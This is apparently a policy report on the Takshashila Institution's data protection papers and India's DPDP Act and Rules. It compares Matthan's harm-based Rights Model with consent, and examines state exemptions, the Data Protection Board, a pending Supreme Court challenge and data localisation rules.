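# The Takshashila Institution on data governance, digital public infrastructure and AI

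## Takshashila and the making of India's data rules

The Takshashila Institution, a public policy think tank in Bengaluru, has worked as an independent, non-partisan non-profit since 2010. It conducts research and runs courses in public policy. Its mission statement, *Welcome to Takshashila*, commits it to freedom, openness, tolerance and pluralism. Its papers on data have a similar liberal bent and mostly argue for tighter limits on the state and fewer barriers to moving data across borders.

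The first group of Takshashila papers dates from 2017 and 2018, when India had no general law on personal data and the government was still deciding what kind to write. India now has such a law, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (the DPDP Act), although most of it will not take effect until May 2027.

### The authors and the status of their papers

The Takshashila Institution places data protection under High-Tech Geopolitics, one of its research areas. Its research page lists five data protection papers from October 2017 to October 2018, each by one or more of Rahul Matthan, Manasa Venkataraman and Ajay Patri. Matthan is a technology lawyer and a partner at the law firm Trilegal, and was then a fellow of Takshashila's Technology and Policy Programme. Venkataraman and Patri wrote with him and edited his work.

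Much of the subject matter of these five papers comes from an earlier one, *Beyond Consent* (Matthan, 2017). Matthan proposed what he called the Rights Model, under which a company answers for the harm it does with personal data whether or not the person agreed to its terms. His argument already included AI. He pointed out that machine learning can build an accurate profile of someone from pieces of data that each look harmless, so a person who agrees to share them cannot know what he is agreeing to.

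Takshashila published these papers under several labels, and they do not necessarily state the institution's own views. *Beyond Consent* is a "discussion document". Matthan writes "we believe" and "we propose" in it, but according to its first endnote, the text "does not necessarily constitute Takshashila's policy recommendations". The "blue papers" report on meetings. *Charting a New Framework for Data Protection in India* (Matthan and Venkataraman, 2017) covers a roundtable that Takshashila held on 4 September 2017 to debate Matthan's proposal, and its recommendations are those of the participants. A second blue paper, *Justice Srikrishna Committee Documents on Data Protection*, does the same for a roundtable of 10 August 2018.

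"Policy advisories" are the papers that Takshashila addresses to government, but this label is less helpful in showing whether a paper gives the institution's views. Patri and Venkataraman (2018) state in the introduction to *Comments to the Draft Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018* that the paper sets out the institution's views. Matthan, Venkataraman and Patri (2017), however, presented the advisory *Privacy, Security and Ownership of Data in the Telecom Sector* as their own submission. It answered a consultation by India's telecom regulator and told the regulator that some of the questions were outside its remit.

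The Rights Model of 2017 is Matthan's proposal, which Takshashila published but did not adopt. Matthan wanted consent to stop counting as a legal defence. Fourteen months later, Patri and Venkataraman commented on Takshashila's behalf on a draft law that relied heavily on consent, and they did not ask for a different foundation. They praised the draft's duty of "fair and reasonable" processing as close to an accountability model, which is a milder form of Matthan's idea. But they also asked for limits on the state's power to bypass consent, which makes sense only if consent has some value.

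### From the privacy judgment to the 2025 Rules

*Beyond Consent* is dated 19 July 2017, before the Supreme Court had settled whether India's Constitution protects privacy. Matthan expected the ruling to make no material difference to his model. On 24 August 2017, nine judges held unanimously in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that privacy is a fundamental right. The case grew out of a retired judge's challenge to the national identity scheme. Under the ruling, the state may still intrude on privacy, but only under a law, for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means. Writing for Takshashila in 2018, Patri and Venkataraman argued that a government notification is not a "law" in the sense *Puttaswamy* requires, so Parliament should write the important definitions into the statute rather than leave them to ministers.

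By the time of the judgment, the government had appointed a committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge, to design a data protection law. The committee published its report and a draft Personal Data Protection Bill on 27 July 2018, and a call for public comments followed on 14 August. Takshashila responded with an advisory dated 28 September. It welcomed the draft as the next logical step after *Puttaswamy* and concentrated on the problems it saw: the exemptions for the state, the restrictions on sending data abroad, the capacity of the proposed regulator, and the discretion left to the regulator and the central government.

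The government revised the draft and introduced it in Parliament in December 2019. The approach also had critics outside Takshashila. The Carnegie Endowment's *Will India's Proposed Data Protection Law Protect Privacy and Promote Growth* (2020) traced the bill's weaknesses to the idea of privacy in *Puttaswamy*, which it said had led the drafters away from the actual market failures of the digital economy. It also argued that stronger consent requirements were unlikely to work. A joint committee of Parliament spent two years on the bill and proposed 81 amendments. In August 2022 the government withdrew the bill and started again.

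The ministry published a draft of the replacement, which was far shorter, in November 2022. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, and the President assented on 11 August. The Act left a great deal to rules, which took another two years. The ministry released draft rules on 3 January 2025 and received 6,915 comments on them, according to *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. The Bureau dates the final DPDP Rules, 2025 to 14 November, while *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*, from the legal news site Bar and Bench, gives 13 November. The later deadlines run from the 13th.

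### What the DPDP Act contains

The Act covers personal data in digital form, including paper records that are later digitised. It applies to processing in India, and to processing abroad connected with offering goods or services to people in India. It excludes purely domestic use and data that people have themselves made public. The Act calls the person the data is about the "data principal", and the body that decides why and how to process it the "data fiduciary". A fiduciary can process data only if the principal has given free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous consent, or if the processing falls under one of nine "legitimate uses", which include state benefits and licences, court orders, medical emergencies and employment. Principals can ask for a summary of their data and the names of those who received it, and can demand correction or erasure, but these rights apply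 only to data that they consented to share or handed over voluntarily. They can also complain, first to the fiduciary and then to the Data Protection Board, and can nominate someone to exercise their rights after death or incapacity. The central government appoints the Board's members for renewable two-year terms. The Board inquires into breaches and can impose penalties of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees). Appeals go to the tribunal that hears telecom disputes.

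### What is in force in December 2026

The Act starts in three stages, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025) fixes section by section.

| Start date | Sections of the Act | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | 1, 2, 18–26, 35, 38–43, and 44 except 44(2) | Definitions, the Board's legal existence, the power to make rules, amendments to some other laws |
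| 13 November 2026 | 6(9) and 27(1)(d) | Registration of consent managers, and the Board's power to inquire into breaches of registration conditions |
| 13 May 2027 | 3–5, the rest of 6, 7–17, the rest of 27, 28–34, 36, 37 and 44(2) | Scope, grounds for processing, duties of fiduciaries, rights of principals, exemptions, transfers abroad, complaints and penalties |

A footnote in the government's online copy of the Act mistakenly lists sections 36 and 37, which let the central government demand information and issue directions, under both the first and last dates. The notification brings them into force in May 2027.

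The first two stages are in force, but they cover the smaller part of the law. Nobody in India can yet use the DPDP Act to see, correct or erase their data, and no fiduciary yet faces a penalty under it. Until May 2027 people depend on older law, chiefly section 43A of the Information Technology Act, 2000, which provides compensation when a company is negligent with sensitive personal data. The DPDP Act will repeal that section. The Press Information Bureau announced the Rules as the "full operationalisation" of the Act, although full operation was still at least eighteen months away.

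The Act rewrote the exemption for personal information in the Right to Information Act, the law under which Indians request government records. This change took effect in November 2025, a year and a half before the privacy rights it accompanies. The Press Information Bureau maintains that officials can still release personal information when the public interest outweighs the harm, because a separate clause allowing this survives.

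The second stage brought in the consent manager, a company that gives people one place to grant, review and withdraw consent across many services. The main condition is that an applicant must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least ₹2 crore (20 million rupees), according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), a news agency report of the official statement. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, stressed that an Indian consent manager owes its duties to the individual, whereas the consent tools on European websites work for the site that installs them.

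Companies send their applications to the Board, which has no members. The ministry advertised for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026 and gave candidates thirty days to apply. The appointments were still not final on 14 November, the day the application portal opened, according to an unnamed ministry official quoted in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

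Takshashila had raised the question of capacity long before. The 2018 draft proposed a Data Protection Authority with a chairperson, six full-time members and 24 functions, and Patri and Venkataraman expected it to be overburdened soon. They asked for regional offices and a study of how many people the work would need. The 2023 Board may need fewer people because it hears cases and leaves rule-making to the government. But it still has to take complaints from a country of 1.4 billion people, and it has about five months to find members and staff before those complaints can begin.

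### Digital public infrastructure and India Stack

While the data law was going through its drafts, India was building some of the largest data systems in the world. Shared digital systems on which government and private firms build services are usually called "digital public infrastructure", or DPI. India's own set, called "India Stack", has layers for identity, payments and data sharing, and no single body owns it.

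Aadhaar, the identity layer, gives each resident who enrols a twelve-digit number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. A bank or a welfare office can check a person's identity by sending the number and, say, a fingerprint to a central database, which reports whether they match. The Unique Identification Authority of India, a statutory body under the central government, owns and runs the database.

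The payments layer is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts instantly through any participating app. The National Payments Corporation of India, a not-for-profit company owned by banks and other payment firms, runs it under the supervision of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Private companies provide most of the apps. By the Corporation's count, UPI's monthly transactions passed 20 billion for the first time in August 2025.

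The data-sharing layer, by contrast, has no central store or switch. It follows a design called the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) and operates mainly in finance, where companies licensed by the Reserve Bank, called account aggregators, pass a person's records from one institution to another with that person's consent. In *Consent Managers under India's DPDP Act and DPDP Rules*, the law firm AZB & Partners traces the Act's consent managers back to this system. The data protection law therefore includes a design from India Stack, along with the assumption that people can protect their own interests by managing consent.

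Matthan's 2017 paper rejects that assumption. Takshashila's authors, the government and other Indian researchers have argued longest about whether consent protects people at all. They also disagree about how much power the state should have over data, including data that identifies nobody. The state writes the rules, appoints the Board, holds the identity database and can exempt its own agencies from the Act. The newest dispute is about AI. India Stack gave the country cheap identity checks and payments on a scale that few other countries have matched, and some people now want to supply data and computing power for AI in the same way. It is unclear whether an approach that worked for payments will also work for training models.

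## Consent or accountability as the basis of data protection

Under what Matthan calls the Consent Model, a company that has a person's consent may process her data for the stated purpose and is not accountable for the consequences. In *Beyond Consent* (2017), he argues that the company should bear the risk of those consequences instead of the person. Six years later, Parliament kept consent at the centre of the DPDP Act, though some of the duties the Act places on companies resemble ones he proposed.

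### Matthan's objections to consent

People sign so many long, confusing contracts that they agree without reading them. Matthan calls this consent fatigue. He cites a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor that if everyone in the United States read privacy policies thoroughly, the lost time would cost the country more than $781 billion. Refusing is often unrealistic too. In Founding Fuel's interview *Consent isn't enough to protect data. We need accountability* (2017), he gave the example of WhatsApp, which people can hardly decline if their friends use nothing else.

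Other research supports his view that few people read the terms they accept. Carnegie India's 2020 paper on the earlier bill cited a study in which users spent a median of six seconds on a software licence and at most 8% read it in full. In another study, of more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites, about two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence. Both studies come from outside India and concern software licences, so they may understate how carefully people read when they apply for a loan.

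His next objection is about linked databases. A person may agree separately to share her fitness, shopping and location data, and even agree to let companies combine them, but she still cannot foresee what the combination will reveal or who will build a business on it.

Machine learning creates a further problem because a company can infer something private from harmless-looking data that it may not have needed consent to collect. *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy* (Sukriti and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that Delhi police used to map the frequency of emergency calls and crimes. Bias in the older records produced "hotspots" where officers policed marginalised communities more heavily. This could happen without any personal data, so a consent form could not have protected the residents.

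Shorter and clearer notices might relieve consent fatigue, but they would help much less with linked databases, and not at all with inferences from data that the law does not cover. This makes inference the hardest of Matthan's objections to answer within the Consent Model.

### How the Rights Model works

Matthan builds his alternative on accountability, autonomy and security. Accountability means liability for harm regardless of consent. Autonomy means that people can restrict what happens to their data after collection, since he thinks nobody can effectively prevent the collection itself. Security is a stricter duty, under which a fiduciary that loses data through poor security faces a fine or imprisonment even if nobody is harmed.

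Companies would not need permission to collect data. They could still ask for it, as global firms must do in other countries, but a signature would not reduce their liability. In place of the power to refuse, people would have four rights against anyone who holds data about them, including companies with which they have no contract. These rights would cover non-personal data as well:

- Fair treatment: a fiduciary may not be biased when it processes data to decide something about a person.
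- Information: a person can learn what a fiduciary holds about her, how it has used the data and who has seen it, and can have errors corrected.
- Data security: a fiduciary must store, process and transfer the data safely.
- The right against processing: a person can make a fiduciary stop. Matthan suggests a dashboard on which she could switch off one use at a time and see what she would lose, such as turn-by-turn directions if she withdrew her location.

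The last of these turns an opt-in system into an opt-out one.

Liability depends on harm, and Matthan lists four kinds. Financial harm includes indirect losses that can be expressed in money. Reputational harm includes the case of a person who cannot find work because of a crime committed in her name. Manipulation of choice occurs when a company uses past data to narrow what a person can see or buy. Discrimination is unfair treatment in goods or services to which a person is entitled. The fiduciary must first try to undo the harm by resetting its records and correcting its algorithm, and must pay compensation if it cannot.

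If several companies handled the data, each is liable for the whole loss, so the victim can claim all of it from the richest. Matthan told Founding Fuel that this would make companies more careful about anonymising data before sharing it. He would also hold companies responsible for unintended bias.

Few people could detect that bias for themselves, so Matthan proposes a profession of certified technical auditors, whom he calls "learned intermediaries". Fiduciaries would first publish the queries they run on their databases, and auditors would look for any unrelated to the purpose of the data. Auditors would then run a black-box audit, comparing an algorithm's inputs with its outputs without seeing how it works. If the results suggested a violation, they could demand access to the algorithm itself. Auditors would recommend corrections, and a Data Commissioner would hear complaints and order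 remedies.

### A loan refused because of caste

Matthan imagines a bank whose machine-learning system uses a pattern in its data to recommend against lending to people from "backward castes", an Indian term for communities that have long ranked low in the caste order. The bank turns down an applicant from one of these castes who has good credit.

Under the Consent Model, she can argue that the bank had no right to base a decision on her data if it used the data without her permission. If she accepted terms that allowed the use, data law gives her no claim, however unfair the decision was.

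Her signature would make no difference under the Rights Model. She could complain to the Data Commissioner that the bank had violated her right to fair treatment, and cite both financial harm and discrimination. A published query about applicants' caste would be strong evidence, since Matthan considers caste clearly irrelevant to a loan. But a system that has learned the pattern may never query caste, because surnames and neighbourhoods can stand in for it. A black-box audit is more likely to expose this, though the auditor would need to know applicants' castes to compare the results. If the complaint succeeded, the bank would have to correct its system, notify others it may have affected, restore her position as far as possible and pay for the remaining loss.

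The DPDP Act will give her some protection once its main provisions take effect. Consent under the Act covers only data necessary for the stated purpose, even if she agreed to more. If the bank had asked for her caste, she could argue that it did not need to know. That argument is much weaker if the system inferred her caste from data the bank did need. The bank must also ensure that the data it uses to make a decision about her is complete, accurate and consistent, but it can still discriminate using accurate data.

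No provision of the Act deals with bias. The Act defines a "lawful purpose" as any purpose that no law expressly forbids, and a borrower's right to a summary of her data and how it is processed does not cover the reasons for a refusal. The government can also exempt startups from the duties to keep data accurate and to provide this summary. Some of the newer lenders that worried Matthan in 2017, which judge borrowers by their phone bills and online shopping, might qualify for these exemptions.

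If she finds a breach anyway, she must complain to the bank before she can go to the Data Protection Board. The Board can send the two sides to mediation, issue binding directions and impose a penalty if it considers the breach significant, but the Act gives it no power to award compensation. Civil courts cannot hear matters that the Board has the power to decide. If the Board finds her complaint false or frivolous, it can make her pay costs, and the maximum penalty for breaching a complainant's duties is ₹10,000. Other laws still apply and may give her a separate claim.

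Earlier drafts dealt more with harm. The 2019 bill provided for compensation to people harmed by a violation, according to Carnegie India. The 2022 draft still defined "harm", but the government removed the definition from the 2023 bill, as the law firm JSA noted in *Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*. Citizen Matters' *The Digital Data Protection Bill 2023* included the criticism that the 2023 bill did not regulate the risks of harm from processing.

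The DPDP Act still differs from the pure Consent Model that Matthan attacked. Fiduciaries must comply with it "irrespective of any agreement to the contrary", and a customer cannot sign away her right to complain. If consent is disputed, the fiduciary must prove that it gave notice and obtained consent. Consent therefore does not excuse a breach of the Act, but the Act does not make a company liable for harm it causes while complying.

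### The money at stake

Matthan would cap damages at 5% of a fiduciary's global turnover, which he thought was about the size of penalties under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. India's 2019 bill also used 4%, with ₹15 crore (150 million rupees) as the alternative, but the DPDP Act sets fixed maximums. The last column below gives the turnover at which Matthan's 5% would equal each fixed maximum.

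| Breach of the DPDP Act | Maximum penalty | Turnover at which 5% is the same sum |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to take reasonable security safeguards | ₹250 crore | ₹5,000 crore |
| Failure to report a data breach, or breach of the duties on children's data | ₹200 crore | ₹4,000 crore |
| Breach of the extra duties on "significant" fiduciaries, which the government designates by factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data | ₹150 crore | ₹3,000 crore |
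| Breach of most other provisions by a fiduciary | ₹50 crore | ₹1,000 crore |

Above a turnover of ₹5,000 crore, Matthan's ceiling is higher than any in the Act. The loan applicant's case would fall in the last row, because the duty to keep data accurate has no penalty of its own. In that row, the two ceilings are equal at a turnover of ₹1,000 crore. For a bank with a turnover of ₹1,00,000 crore (one trillion rupees), Matthan's limit would be ₹5,000 crore, a hundred times the Act's. The government can raise the Act's maximums by notification, but only to twice their original level.

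The ceilings limit different kinds of payment. Matthan's applies to compensation, which depends on what the victim lost, and compensation for one refused loan would be far less than 5% of a large bank's turnover. The cap would matter if thousands of people claimed, and he leaves open whether it applies to each complaint or to all of them together. It could also leave a small firm's customers with less than they lost. A lender with a turnover of ₹1 crore would pay at most ₹5 lakh (500,000 rupees), although he also promises victims compensation for their full loss.

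Compensation under the Rights Model goes to the person harmed, whereas penalties under the DPDP Act go to the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account. The loan applicant would therefore receive nothing even if the Board imposed the maximum penalty. She would have little financial reason to complain once the Act has repealed section 43A, the older route to compensation.

### The case for keeping consent

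Consent lets a person refuse before anything has happened to her. Participants in Takshashila's September 2017 roundtable, including people from the Internet Freedom Foundation, the Centre for Internet and Society and the Omidyar Network, discussed this as a matter of agency. According to the blue paper Venkataraman and Patri prepared on the meeting, the participants reasoned that someone who distrusts a company's terms can stay away, while someone who trusts the company may knowingly accept a risk. A law that overrides her decision could look paternalistic.

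The Rights Model is vulnerable here because it does not restrict collection. A woman may not want a company to hold her medical history, even if she can show no loss. She can order the company to stop processing it, but only after she discovers that the company has it. Matthan acknowledged in the interview that this is hard when companies gather data in the background and combine it to build profiles. In *Puttaswamy*, the Supreme Court treated privacy as valuable in itself. On that view, the company has already wronged her, and a remedy that requires further harm comes too late.

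The Srikrishna committee agreed with much of the case against consent. Its report, as Carnegie India quotes it, concluded that "on the internet today, consent does not work", but the committee considered this a practical problem that better-designed consent could solve. Carnegie India replied that the committee had no empirical evidence for this, and that more disclosure could worsen the overload. The same doubt applies to the DPDP Act, which requires consent requests to be in plain language and to offer a choice of English or any language in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. This makes the requests easier to read but doesn't reduce how often people receive them.

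The roundtable also considered a compromise called "consent+". Consent would normally govern the relationship between a person and a company, but the company would be accountable where one could reasonably infer that the person had not agreed to harm or the likelihood of it. Under Carnegie India's narrower proposal, the law would respect willing consent except where a regulator had listed a contract term as too harmful.

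Consent+ would probably cover the refused loan, since someone who agrees to a credit check does not agree to be refused a loan because of their caste. Matthan's example is therefore a good argument against consent as a defence, but it does not justify letting companies collect data without asking. To justify that, he has to rely on his broader claim that consent at the point of collection is already meaningless.

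### Proving harm and detecting bias

A law based on harm has to define when harm begins. Participants in the 2017 roundtable raised the case of a company that identifies someone by combining data from separate sources. They asked whether the identification alone should make the company liable, or whether the person would have to wait for actual damage. They also expected that it would be hard to trace harm to one of many companies that had held the data. Joint liability partly solves that, but the victim still has to show that data processing caused the harm, and a rejected borrower, for example, may never learn why the bank turned her down.

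The auditors are supposed to fill this gap, but Matthan concedes that they would have no agreed standard of bias. He leaves the matter to their discretion, subject to checks by the Data Commissioner. One reasonable auditor might expect a bank to approve the same share of applicants from every caste, while another might ask only that it treat applicants with the same repayment record alike. They could disagree about the same bank, because it can meet either standard without meeting the other.

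Matthan himself identifies timing as another weakness, since a biased pattern can go unnoticed for years and affect many people in the meantime. He calls the audits "post-default measures" and lists preventing bias among the questions that need more work.

Participants in the roundtable were sceptical of audits because India's existing security audits, mainly through its computer emergency response agency, CERT-In, often added cost and complexity without improving security much. They were particularly worried about startups. Matthan would make audits compulsory only for larger companies and those that could cause serious harm. Yet he told Founding Fuel that some of the worst leaks would come from small players, which is a reason not to exempt them. Participants also questioned his assumption that companies could publish their database queries without revealing proprietary information, and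 thought the idea would be easier to apply to government bodies.

Sukriti and Srivastava, of National Law University Delhi, suggest addressing the problem of proof by drawing on a "right to reasonable inferences" proposed by the scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. Before processing any data, a company would have to explain why the data is a valid basis for its inference, why the inference is appropriate for the decision and whether its method is reliable. Nobody would need to show harm first. The bank would have to defend its lending model before it rejected anyone, which also addresses the timing problem. However, companies would face a heavy burden of disclosure, even for harmless models, and someone would still have to judge whether their explanations were good enough.

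### Takshashila researchers on the Act and the Rules

In November 2025, Takshashila researchers Adya Madhavan and Anwesha Sen discussed the final Rules under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act in *Deconstructing the DPDPA*, an episode of the institution's daily podcast. According to its description, the episode covered consent, data retention, children's data and grievance handling, and was meant mainly "to pose questions".

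Sen had taken firmer positions on the January 2025 draft in Deccan Herald's *DPDP rules and a missed opportunity*. Sen doubted that consent can be informed in a country where, by one research centre's estimate, only 12% of people over 15 are computer literate. That figure doesn't measure whether people understand a privacy notice, but it does suggest that many would struggle to manage their consent online. Sen also asked whether a company erases all of a user's data when they withdraw consent, and how the user could check. The Act requires the company to erase the data unless a law requires it to keep it, but gives users no obvious way to verify the erasure.

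Sen was also concerned that the exemption for publicly available data could let companies scrape photographs from social media and train facial recognition on them. The exemption is narrower than the article suggests, because it applies only to data made public by the person it concerns or by someone legally required to publish it. It would still cover photographs that people post openly of themselves.

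Sen was partly right to object that the draft Rules provided no independent body for regular audits or grievances and left companies to decide what counted as an "appropriate" complaints system. The Act does require significant fiduciaries to appoint an independent data auditor, and people can take unresolved complaints to the Board. But the company chooses the auditor, who checks compliance with an Act that does not mention bias, a much narrower task than Matthan's learned intermediaries would have had.

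Sen also found the draft's security standards too vague, whereas Matthan found them too prescriptive. In *The Digital Data Protection Rules Have Hits and Misses* (2025), a column for Mint that month, he complained that every fiduciary, however small, would have to adopt at least seven types of safeguard, and argued that companies should decide what was reasonable for them. He also opposed making companies report a breach as soon as they became aware of it, because he thought they would report too much and people would learn to ignore the warnings. This was a considerable change from 2017, when he wanted the law to spell out security obligations in detail and require notice within 24 hours of even a suspected breach. The column was broadly favourable to the draft Rules and did not return to the Rights Model.

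They also differed on children, whom the Act defines as anyone under 18. A fiduciary needs verifiable parental consent before processing a child's data. Sen pointed out that the draft depended on children admitting their age, and feared that companies would demand proof of identity from everyone. In *Addressing the White Elephant in the Room*, Abhijeet Menon and Sandhyashree Karanth of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, another Indian think tank, similarly argue that the final Rules force platforms to collect more sensitive data than they otherwise would, even though they are part of a privacy law. The final Rules relax the requirement for some services, including clinics, schools and crèches, but only for limited purposes such as health care and safety, as the law firm ELP explains in *Processing of children's personal data under the DPDP Act* (2025).

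Matthan was more hopeful, because the draft let companies rely on virtual tokens linked to a person's identity and age. If a body such as the Aadhaar authority issued them, a website could confirm that a user was an adult without learning who she was. Both adults and children would need tokens, since a website can identify children only by checking every user.

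## How much power the state should have over data

In *Beyond Consent*, Matthan proposed defining "data controller", the older name for a data fiduciary, to include any public or private body that collects information from people. Under his Rights Model, a ministry or a police force would answer for harm on the same terms as a bank. Most data protection laws let investigators and security agencies collect data without consent. Matthan saw no need for that exception, because no data controller would need consent under his law.

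An agency might still have good reason to breach people's data rights, for example to protect national security. For such cases, Matthan suggested a special court, similar to the US court that approves surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The government would need the court's approval before beginning any broad investigation that affected privacy. The judges would consider whether the line of inquiry justified the intrusion, whether the data suited the purpose and whether the agency wanted more than it needed. They could also check who else would receive the data.

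Approval in advance is valuable because people under covert surveillance don't know they have anything to complain about. But Matthan's court would deal only with broad investigations. An agency monitoring a single journalist would only have to avoid harming her, and she would have to discover the monitoring before she could seek a remedy. The American court usually hears only the government's side, and for decades it approved almost every application. Matthan did not say whether anyone would argue against the government in the Indian version.

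### Takshashila's reply to the 2018 draft

The Srikrishna committee, which wrote the first draft of the data protection law, thought the state needed more freedom than this. Security surveillance is covert, so agencies cannot ask for consent, and the committee reasoned that limits on purpose and storage could be dropped too. Police often cannot tell where an investigation will lead, so a strict duty to specify a purpose might obstruct them. The 2018 draft therefore exempted both surveillance and police investigations from most of its safeguards. It still required that a law authorise the processing and that the processing be necessary, proportionate, secure, and "fair and reasonable".

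Patri and Venkataraman replied, on Takshashila's behalf, that the absence of consent was no reason to drop the other limits, which the draft kept for several other kinds of processing without consent. They also found the argument about police work too unclear to justify the exemption, but they were willing to rely on the duty of fair and reasonable processing as a "safety blanket". They were firmer about judicial oversight, which they wanted the bill to make a precondition for both exemptions. The committee's report had recommended that future surveillance laws include such oversight, but the bill, the only one of the two that would be binding, did not mention it. Patri and Venkataraman did not specify which court would provide the oversight or what the judges should examine.

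They also objected to clauses that let the state process data without consent to provide services and benefits. They asked for a consent requirement and for limits on the purposes for which departments could use the data. The limits would probably have protected people more than consent, since someone who depends on a food subsidy can hardly refuse the terms.

Patri and Venkataraman also pointed out that the draft tied penalties to turnover, which a government department does not have. The draft gave the proposed regulator 24 functions, and they wanted it to have more capacity and less work. They proposed an independent professional body to regulate data auditors, much as the Bar Council of India regulates lawyers.

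### The exemptions in the DPDP Act

In 2023, Parliament gave the state wider exemptions than those in the draft Takshashila had criticised. Section 17 of the DPDP Act treats the investigation of offences differently from the work of agencies that the central government chooses to exempt.

| Safeguard | 2018 draft, for security and policing | DPDP Act, for investigating offences | DPDP Act, for agencies the government exempts |
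|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the exemption | A separate law must authorise the processing | The Act itself | A government notification |
| Test of necessity and proportionality | Yes | No | No |
| Duty of fair and reasonable processing | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to keep data secure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judicial oversight | No, though the committee's report recommended it | No | No |

The wording on investigations is particularly loose. *Section 17 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Indian Kanoon, 2023) applies the exemptions for legal claims and courts only where the processing is "necessary", but for offences it requires only that the processing be "in the interest of" preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting them.

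Anandan (2026), in *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, identifies two further powers. The state can keep data that has served its purpose. For five years after the Act commences, the government can exempt any fiduciary or class of fiduciaries from any provision, for as long as it specifies. Anandan contrasts this with the European Union, which has a separate data protection law for the police that limits retention and requires records of access and independent supervision. The European example weakens the Srikrishna committee's argument because it shows that a legislature can adapt data rules to investigators' needs instead of removing most of the rules.

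Patri and Venkataraman got some of what they wanted. The Act's maximum penalties do not depend on turnover, so the Board can penalise a department as easily as a company. A public body with no turnover can also count as a "significant" fiduciary because of the volume of its data, but neither change helps when an agency is exempt.

The Board's independence is doubtful too. The Cabinet Secretary, two other senior officials and two outside experts recommend candidates for chairperson. The government also decides whether to reappoint members, so a member who wants another term has a reason to avoid ruling against a ministry.

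### The challenge in the Supreme Court

Venkatesh Nayak, a right-to-information campaigner, challenged these provisions in the Supreme Court on 2 February 2026. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026), the petition contests the exemptions for investigations and state agencies, how the Board is chosen, and the change to the Right to Information Act. It also contests section 36, which lets the central government demand information from any fiduciary, and a rule that can stop the fiduciary from telling the person concerned. On 16 February the Court asked the government to respond, refused to suspend the Act and referred the case to a larger bench.

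Other petitioners have joined. *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI*, by the law firm Fox Mandal, reports that one group argues the Act falls short of *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 privacy judgment, and the Srikrishna committee's report. The group also objects that victims of a data breach receive no compensation. At a hearing on 7 August, the petitioners focused on access to government records and the risk to investigative journalism. That part of the Act is already in force, but sections 17 and 36 take effect in May 2027. The government had not yet filed its reply.

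On 27 October the Court asked for a response to a new request to suspend the challenged provisions, as Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reported. It listed the matter for 17 November with the pending petitions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026).

The government has a reasonable argument that an exemption from the DPDP Act does not authorise surveillance. An exempt agency still needs a legal power to intercept a call, for example, and *Puttaswamy* still requires its intrusion to be proportionate. But a person who suspects an exempt agency of misusing her data has to bring a constitutional case, which is much harder than complaining to a regulator.

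In a separate case, the Court agreed in August 2026 to hear A. A. Rahim, a member of Parliament who objects to the Delhi police using live facial recognition and collecting fingerprints at a protest site. Two private companies allegedly store the data. Anandan expects the exemption for investigations to cover such processing and concludes that the Act will not regulate it at all. That is slightly overstated, because the duty to keep the data secure would remain, but the protesters would have no right under the Act to see their data or have it erased.

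### Data localisation

The 2018 draft also gave the state control over where companies kept personal data. It had three tiers:

- Personal data in general could leave India, but the fiduciary had to keep a copy on a server there. Transfers also had to meet conditions, such as contract terms approved by the regulator or a destination approved by the government.
- Sensitive personal data, such as health and financial records, faced similar conditions, but the government could not waive the local copy.
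- Critical personal data had to stay in India, with very few exceptions. The government would decide what counted as critical.

The Srikrishna committee hoped that storing data locally would give Indian police quicker access to evidence than requesting it from foreign governments. It also wanted to reduce dependence on undersea cables, make foreign surveillance harder and support an Indian AI industry.

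Patri and Venkataraman thought only critical personal data should have to stay in India. Local servers and copies would be expensive, and foreign companies might avoid the country if they could not share customer data internally across borders. In their view, the draft had already encouraged protectionist policies for online shopping and pharmacies. They argued that a duty to process data fairly would protect people wherever their data was held. For ordinary transfers, they preferred compulsory audits to approval by the regulator.

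They also wanted Parliament to define critical data in the statute, so that ministers could not extend the category by notification. The committee's report linked the term to the national interest, including anything relevant to the working of the economy, which they considered far too broad. Yet they themselves recommended covering data "crucial to the Indian national interest", and only their later reference to the security of the state narrows this. A minister who wanted to protect Indian companies could use the first phrase to justify doing so.

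The advisory is strongest on cost and weakest on law enforcement, because it does not address how police can get evidence held abroad. Keeping a copy of the data in India might help them, but it would do little against foreign surveillance because the original could still be overseas. Even a ban on transfers would not fully prevent foreign access, because American law can require American companies to produce data they control wherever they store it.

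The DPDP Act drops the three tiers and the general duty to keep a local copy. Companies can send personal data to any country unless the government restricts transfers there. Stricter rules in other laws still apply, such as the Reserve Bank's 2018 requirement that payment companies store payment data only in India.

The DPDP Rules, 2025 restore some of the government's control. Under Rule 13, the government can specify personal data that significant fiduciaries must not send abroad, along with data about its movement. A committee that the government sets up will advise it. Rule 15 lets the government set conditions for making data available to foreign states and bodies they control. Both rules take effect in May 2027.

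Takshashila's preference for free transfer has therefore become the default. However, Rule 13 resembles the old category of critical data, except that it applies only to significant fiduciaries. The government can still extend it without going back to Parliament, which was Patri and Venkataraman's main worry about the definition.

### Domestic cloud and sovereign computing

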